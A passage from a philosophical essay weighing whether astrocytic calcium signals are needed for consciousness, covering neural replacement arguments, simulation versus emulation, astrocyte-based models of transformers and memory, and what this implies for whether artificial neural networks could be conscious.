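The devices in premise 1 would have to do a lot, but they need only be possible in principle. Premise 4 is also plausible, since people lose many brain cells without suddenly losing consciousness. Most of the disagreement is about premise 5. Halfway through the operation, the woman looks at a ripe tomato and says it is bright red. If her experience were fading, she might be seeing only a dull pink, yet she would be sincere, calm and able to reason perfectly. Chalmers claimed only that this is very implausible as an account of how minds work, not that it is a contradiction.

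Defenders of the property reading can reply as they did in the red apple case. Her neurons behave as before, so she will judge that the tomato is bright red whatever she experiences. Similarly, a float in a car's fuel tank normally moves the needle on the gauge. If a mechanic replaces the float with a device that sends the same signals, the needle will still move correctly, but that isn't evidence that the float is still there. On this view, calcium signals used to help cause her judgments about her feelings, and now something else does. She is mistaken because that link has been broken, though she can't notice it.

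Real people can be badly mistaken about their experience, too. Some patients whose visual cortex has been destroyed insist that they can see. Chalmers could answer that these patients have damaged brains and often reason poorly about their condition, whereas the woman's thinking is intact. These cases make large errors about experience more plausible, but they don't show that such errors can occur without any change in how the brain functions.

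The property theorist's reply is consistent, but if a device without calcium would lead people to make the same reports, no report can show that feeling depends on calcium itself rather than on what calcium does. The case for calcium would have to rest on something else, such as a general theory that explains why calcium is special. Pereira and Robertson have not supplied a theory that rules out other physical processes in the brain.

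If the argument succeeds, it counts against the property reading. It does not show that astrocytes are constituents on the role reading, because someone who thinks they are only modulators or enabling conditions also expects experience to survive the operation. It also does not show that a neuron-only emulation would have experiences, because the surgeon replaces what the astrocytes do, while the emulation leaves it out. Supporters of integrated information theory would reject the argument because they think experience can depend on the physical causes inside each device, even if its inputs and outputs are exactly right.

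### Simulating a calcium wave and having one

Going from the woman with devices in her head to an emulation on a computer is a further step, because her devices handle real glutamate and potassium, while the emulation only represents them. When an emulated astrocyte's calcium rises, a number in the computer's memory increases, but no calcium moves through a cell.

Whether simulating a calcium wave could produce feeling depends on whether feeling is more like heat or addition. On the property reading, feeling is like heat, and the simulation no more produces it than a simulated heater warms a room. On the role reading, feeling is more like addition, which a simulated calculator does perform because it goes through the right steps. A simulation that reproduces the right causal relations could then have the feeling without any calcium.

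The terms used in brain emulation research can obscure the difference between modeling a calcium wave and producing one. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. For example, a chatbot trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but would probably make up an answer about a childhood event the diary didn't mention. An emulation should be able to retrieve the memory, or report that it had none. But an emulation in this sense still contains no calcium wave, even if it closely models the causes and effects of one.

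The two readings can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of machines. Suppose one is a complete emulation of a human brain, including its astrocytes, on an ordinary computer. The other runs a crude neuron-only program connected to a dish of living astrocytes, whose calcium waves have little effect on what the program does. If feeling simply is such a wave, the machine with the dish could feel something and the complete emulation could not. If what matters is the work that astrocytes do, the emulation is the stronger candidate for feeling, and the living cells in the dish add almost nothing.

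## What artificial neural networks would lack

An artificial neural network is a program built from simple units, loosely modeled on neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. A common version is

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where the *x*s are inputs, the *w*s are weights and *b* is a constant. Training changes the weights until the network does its task well enough.

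Leaving out astrocytes matters to whether an artificial neural network could be conscious only if they contribute something that experience needs in any system and the network lacks it. The omission is not in itself a failure, as it could be in a brain emulation, because the network does not copy a particular brain. A network that translates text, for example, is not meant to reproduce anyone's mental functions, and it also leaves out most of what neurons do, including transmitter release.

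### What an astrocyte would add

Astrocytes adjust synapses slowly, depending partly on how aroused the animal is. Many artificial networks also have slow control that depends on context. A recurrent network feeds some of its output back in as input, so a value it holds for many steps can change how it responds. A large language model, a network trained to continue text, usually keeps its weights fixed while it answers, but an instruction at the start of a conversation can affect everything it writes afterward. One difference is that an astrocyte's calcium level keeps changing between stimuli, whereas a language model's state changes only when it processes more text. But a programmer could add a variable that changes with time.

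Astrocytes also pool signals from many synapses and can act on many in return. Artificial networks often do something similar through layer normalization, which rescales each value in a layer using the average and spread of all the layer's values, so every unit affects every other without a direct connection. An astrocyte pools activity within its own territory, but software could restrict the pooling in the same way.

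A program can simulate calcium signaling with a variable that rises and falls as calcium does in an astrocyte, but running the program moves electrons through transistors rather than calcium ions through a cell.

### An astrocyte inside a transformer

Most large language models use a design called the transformer. Its main step, self-attention, lets the network combine information from different words according to how relevant they are to the word it is processing. With three words to draw on, the calculation is

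output = (*s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + *s*₃*v*₃) / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃)

Each *s* is a word's relevance score, and each *v* represents the information the word carries, in practice as a long list of numbers. If the scores are 6, 3 and 1 and the values are 10, 20 and 40, the output is 160 / 10 = 16. Without the division, the output would tend to grow with every additional word.

It is hard to see how neurons alone would do this division, because it requires a total over all the words, including earlier ones. In *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes* (2023), Leo Kozachkov, Ksenia Kastanenka and Dmitry Krotov proposed that an astrocyte could supply the total. As words arrive, synapses between neurons change in proportion to the activity on both sides, building up the sum in the numerator. The astrocyte builds up the denominator from the same activity and scales the synapses by it. The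 scheme approximates the scores, so its output is close to a transformer's but not identical.

The proposal shows that neurons and astrocytes could carry out self-attention if they had the right properties, but it doesn't show that any brain does this. People also learn language from far less text than transformers need. *Augmenting learning in neuro-embodied systems through neurobiological first principles*, a 2024 review, makes a similar point about how much data and energy these networks use.

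Even if the proposal is right, it gives no reason to think that language models lack anything. In the proposal, astrocytes supply a total that every standard transformer already calculates. If supplying that total were all that astrocytes contributed to experience, language models would already have the equivalent.

### Storing memories between synapses

Two of the same researchers later gave astrocytes a larger role. In *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023, final version 2025), Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov modeled a network that recalls a whole pattern from a damaged or partial version.

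The classic model of this kind of memory is the Hopfield network, in which each neuron affects the others through ordinary two-neuron connections. In the new model, an astrocyte process sits at every synapse, and calcium or another signal passes between the processes. The strength of one synapse therefore depends on activity at other synapses. After some simplification, the push on neuron *i* is

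push on neuron *i* = sum over all memories of *ξ*ᵢ × (overlap)³

Here *ξ*ᵢ is the state that a memory assigns to neuron *i*, either +1 or −1. The overlap is the number of neurons whose current state matches the memory minus the number that do not match. A Hopfield network uses the same rule without the cube.

Suppose a network has 100 neurons and starts from a damaged pattern that matches the correct memory at 80 of them. The overlap is 80 − 20 = 60. Twenty other memories each match at 55 neurons, so each has an overlap of 10. At some neuron, all twenty might have the opposite state from the correct memory. A Hopfield network weights each memory by its overlap, so together they would outweigh the correct memory by 200 to 60, and the neuron would take the wrong state. If the overlaps are cubed, the correct memory outweighs the others by 216,000 to 20,000.

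Because close matches count for so much more, the network can hold many more memories before they interfere with one another. The maximum number of memories grows roughly as *N*³, where *N* is the number of neurons. The network has about *N*² parts, counting neurons, synapses and astrocyte processes, so the number of memories per part grows in proportion to *N*. In an earlier design that used extra neurons instead of astrocytes, the number of memories per part stayed constant as the network grew.

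The result depends on counting parts rather than the connections between them. Kozachkov and colleagues estimate that each process needs about *K* / *N* connections to other processes to store *K* memories. With 1,000 neurons and a billion memories, that is a million connections for each of a million processes, or a trillion in all. By the same estimate, each connection stores about one bit, as in a Hopfield network. The astrocyte increases capacity by adding a very large number of places to store information.

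A real astrocyte probably doesn't have so many independently adjustable connections. If the memories were random, the rule for storing them would also make about half of these connections negative, so that a rise of calcium in one process would lower it in another, which simple diffusion can't do. The team leaves the question of how detailed the communication inside an astrocyte is to future experiments.

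The simulations were small. In one, the network stored 25 pictures and correctly retrieved the four that the team tested. In another, the team trained it to fill in pictures with about 40 percent of their pixels hidden. These tests show that the design can work, but not that its capacity grows as the theory predicts. To derive the formula, the team treated astrocytes as faster than neurons. This assumption doesn't change which patterns the network can settle into, but with realistic speeds the network might take much longer to reach them.

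The model predicts that blocking the spread of calcium inside astrocytes will impair recall. Mice without the receptor IP3R2 lack nearly all calcium rises that spread through a whole astrocyte, but they still remembered their tasks a day or two after learning them. This suggests that recent memories don't depend on calcium spreading through the whole cell, although more local spread might be enough.

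Whatever astrocytes do for memory in the brain, an artificial network can store a great deal without them. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a neuron-only network whose memory capacity grows exponentially with its number of hidden neurons, the ones that don't directly represent the pattern.

### Astrocytes as slow controllers

A third design makes use of the slowness of astrocytes. Gong, Pasqualetti and colleagues (2023), in *Astrocytes as a mechanism for meta-plasticity and contextually-guided network function*, modeled astrocytes that control how synapses change. The strength *w* of a synapse between two neurons follows

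*τ* × d*w*/d*t* = −*b* × *w* + *c* × (joint activity of the two neurons) + *d* × (astrocyte output)

The first term makes the synapse's strength drift back toward zero, and the second changes it when both neurons are active. The third lets the astrocyte raise or lower it, depending on the sign of *d*. The astrocyte responds to the neurons and to an outside signal about the context, such as how alert the animal is.

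Gong and colleagues set *b* = 1.6, *c* = 12 and *d* = −4 for one synapse in their example. If the neurons' joint activity stays at 0.5 and the astrocyte's output is 0, the synapse settles at (12 × 0.5) / 1.6 = 3.75. In the second context, where the astrocyte's output is 1, the same neuronal activity leaves the synapse only a third as strong, at (6 − 4) / 1.6 = 1.25.

One study examined a circuit of two neurons and one astrocyte, in which the astrocyte changed 100 times more slowly than the neurons. The neurons had one fixed point (a state they would stay in if undisturbed) when the astrocyte's output was low, and three when it was high. A gradual change in the astrocyte could therefore switch the circuit abruptly from one pattern of activity to another.

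Gong and colleagues then used larger networks for a task like choosing among slot machines whose payout odds change from time to time. The networks with slow astrocytes learned much more reliably than networks in which everything changed at the same speed, and better than standard methods for such problems. This is evidence that combining fast and slow variables helps, but nothing in the equations requires the slow variable to be an astrocyte. The study also provides little evidence about pooling over thousands of synapses, because each model astrocyte affected the connections between only two neurons.

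### What follows for artificial systems

If astrocytes are only enabling conditions or modulators of brain activity, their absence from an artificial network isn't evidence either way about whether the network is conscious. The network has no glutamate for astrocytes to clear, and it gets its energy from a power supply. Similarly, an electric motor runs without the spark plugs that a gasoline engine needs. This doesn't make artificial networks any more likely to be conscious, but the case against their consciousness would have to rest on something other than missing astrocytes.

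If astrocytes matter to consciousness because of the role they play, software could supply whatever is missing. If that role is only slow control shared across many connections, some artificial networks may already have it. If it also includes responding to arousal, changing between stimuli and controlling how synapses learn, most networks lack part of it, but designs like that of Gong and colleagues show how to add it. Anyone who claims that AI systems lack the role of astrocytes therefore needs to specify that role.

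An artificial network that reproduced the function of astrocytes might still lack everything else that experience requires. If astrocytes contribute to consciousness through their functional role, they do so as part of a larger system, and copying that role would not reproduce the rest of the system. The heating system of a large office building has a similar function, combining readings from many sensors and slowly adjusting many radiators, but few people think it feels anything.

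If consciousness depends on a physical property of astrocytes, simulating them in software would not help, but different hardware might. If that property is calcium moving through living cells, a conscious machine would need living tissue or something chemically very similar. If it is more general, such as a slow physical wave in a continuous material, engineers might be able to build it without cells. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons more closely than ordinary processors do, could have the more general property but not the calcium-based one.

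Even if the property reading is true of people, it may not be true of every possible mind. Human feelings might be calcium waves while another being's feelings are a different physical process. To rule out consciousness in machines, a defender of the property reading needs the stronger claim that all experience requires calcium signals. Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, recommends judging evidence by whether it bears on a biological requirement for consciousness. Most experiments on astrocytes would fail this test. For example, mice wake more slowly when researchers interfere with their astrocytes, but that doesn't show what every conscious system must contain.

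### Wider arguments from biology

Several philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that ordinary computers could be conscious, for reasons that mostly have little to do with astrocytes. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. He opposes computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. The same program can run on different computers, but what brain cells do is hard to separate from how they keep themselves alive. Seth cites evidence that some neurons fire partly to prevent a buildup of damaging chemicals.

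Seth links experience to the regulation of the body. The brain predicts the body's condition and acts to keep it within safe limits, and emotions may be how this regulation feels. Living cells also continually rebuild themselves, and computers do not. Seth concludes that a conscious machine would probably have to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily made of carbon-based cells. He presents this view as plausible but unproven.

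Seth doesn't rely on glia in his argument or give astrocytes special status. If self-maintenance is what matters, astrocytes qualify, but so do neurons and liver cells. Under his argument, the metabolic work of astrocytes would matter more than the calcium waves in Pereira's theory. Seth doesn't claim that all living things are conscious, and he leaves open what distinguishes those that are.

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) suggests that experience depends on large-scale rhythms of electrical activity together with the connections between neurons, and concludes that conscious AI would need new hardware. He describes an experiment in which flies saw two objects flickering at different rates. Rhythms in a fly's brain tended to lock onto the flicker of the larger object, which flies normally prefer. When researchers made the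 smaller object more attractive by activating a reward circuit, the rhythms locked onto its flicker instead.

He does not discuss glia either. Experiments in mice suggest that astrocytes help to start or sustain some brain rhythms, so on his view they could matter as modulators. But hardware that produced suitable rhythms by other means would not need them.

Another philosopher, Ned Block, distinguishes a role from its realizer, the physical mechanism that fills it, in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026). A thermostat's role is to turn on the heating when a room gets cold, and its realizer may be a bending metal strip or a chip. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block argues that theories of consciousness have neglected the possibility that the biological realizers are necessary. This argument is close to the property reading but doesn't by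 itself favor astrocytes. Block's candidate for a necessary realizer, according to Godfrey-Smith, is the alternation between electrical and chemical signals, which neurons provide whenever an action potential releases transmitter.

The philosopher Rosa Cao includes glia among the biological details that simple pictures of the brain leave out. Her argument concerns how closely those details depend on one another. One of her examples, as Seth recounts, is nitric oxide, a signaling chemical that passes freely through cell membranes. Artificial neurons would have to detect it in so many places that replacing real neurons with them may not be feasible. Astrocytes pose a similar problem because a single astrocyte responds to many chemicals and affects thousands of synapses while also feeding neurons.

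Cao's argument is compatible with functionalism. Astrocytes might matter because of what they do, but doing all of it might require something very like an astrocyte. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, likewise holds that a functionalist can deny that very different materials could support a mind like ours. On this view, the practical difference between the role reading and the property reading is small. A 2026 keynote abstract from the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology goes further and proposes that roles and realizers are inseparable in living, conscious beings.

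### How functionalists reply

Functionalists can accept that brains are complicated and still ask which details matter. Godfrey-Smith objects that no artificial part would behave exactly like the cell it replaced, because small differences in timing would remain. David Chalmers replies that brain cells are noisy and never respond in exactly the same way twice, so a replacement only has to stay within the cell's normal range of variation. Astrocytic calcium signals vary a lot between occasions, so a fairly rough copy of an astrocyte might be enough. Godfrey-Smith answers that small differences add up over time and that the noise is part of how the system works. These points make an exact copy unlikely, but they don't show that the remaining differences would remove experience.

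Seth compares a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. A participant in the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* objects that simulating a computation carries it out. As with the simulated calcium wave, this objection works only if experience is a kind of computation, which Seth denies.

Functionalists can also question how special the biological properties are. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. The blog post about Block raises a related problem, that the mechanisms beneath the brain's computations might themselves be computational. For example, an astrocyte's response to glutamate is a physical mechanism that affects neurons, but it also has inputs, thresholds and outputs that a program could reproduce. Block answers that if we keep looking at smaller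 parts, we eventually reach something that is not computational. A functionalist can agree and still ask why experience should depend on that level.

### Is there an independent reason to choose calcium?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) that it is often unclear which property of living things computers are supposed to lack, or why it matters. Supporters of the property reading name the calcium signal, but they still have to explain why that signal matters without assuming that astrocytes carry experience.

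Even if functionalism is false, it doesn't follow that experience depends on astrocytes. Block may be right that arguments from gradual replacement assume what they are meant to prove. But if experience depends on physical properties, there are many candidates besides astrocytic calcium, including electric fields, neuronal metabolism and the calcium inside neurons.

Seth observes that every being we know to be conscious is alive, but this doesn't show that consciousness depends on calcium in astrocytes in particular, because these beings also have neurons, in which calcium triggers transmitter release. If consciousness did depend on astrocytic calcium, the two should at least rise and fall together within one animal. But in mice, astrocytic calcium is lowest in REM sleep, the stage in which people most often report vivid dreams.

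A better reason would be that the property explains something about experience. Godfrey-Smith applies this test to Block's suggestion and objects that the alternation between electrical and chemical signals might just be a good way to build a brain. He thinks large-scale rhythms do better on this test, because many senses and moods can affect one shared pattern of activity, much as an experience combines sights, sounds and moods. Block objects that if such rhythms mattered so much, flickering electric lights should have obvious effects on experience.

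Astrocytic calcium might help explain moods, since both last much longer than a single perception. The explanation would be that calcium changes slowly and influences many synapses. Anything else that did the same would explain moods equally well, which supports the role reading. The explanation would support the property reading only if it depended on a feature of calcium that no other slow signal could share, and neither Pereira nor Robertson has identified one.

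A general theory of which physical processes are conscious could provide the missing reason, but integrated information theory doesn't, because it doesn't require calcium for consciousness.
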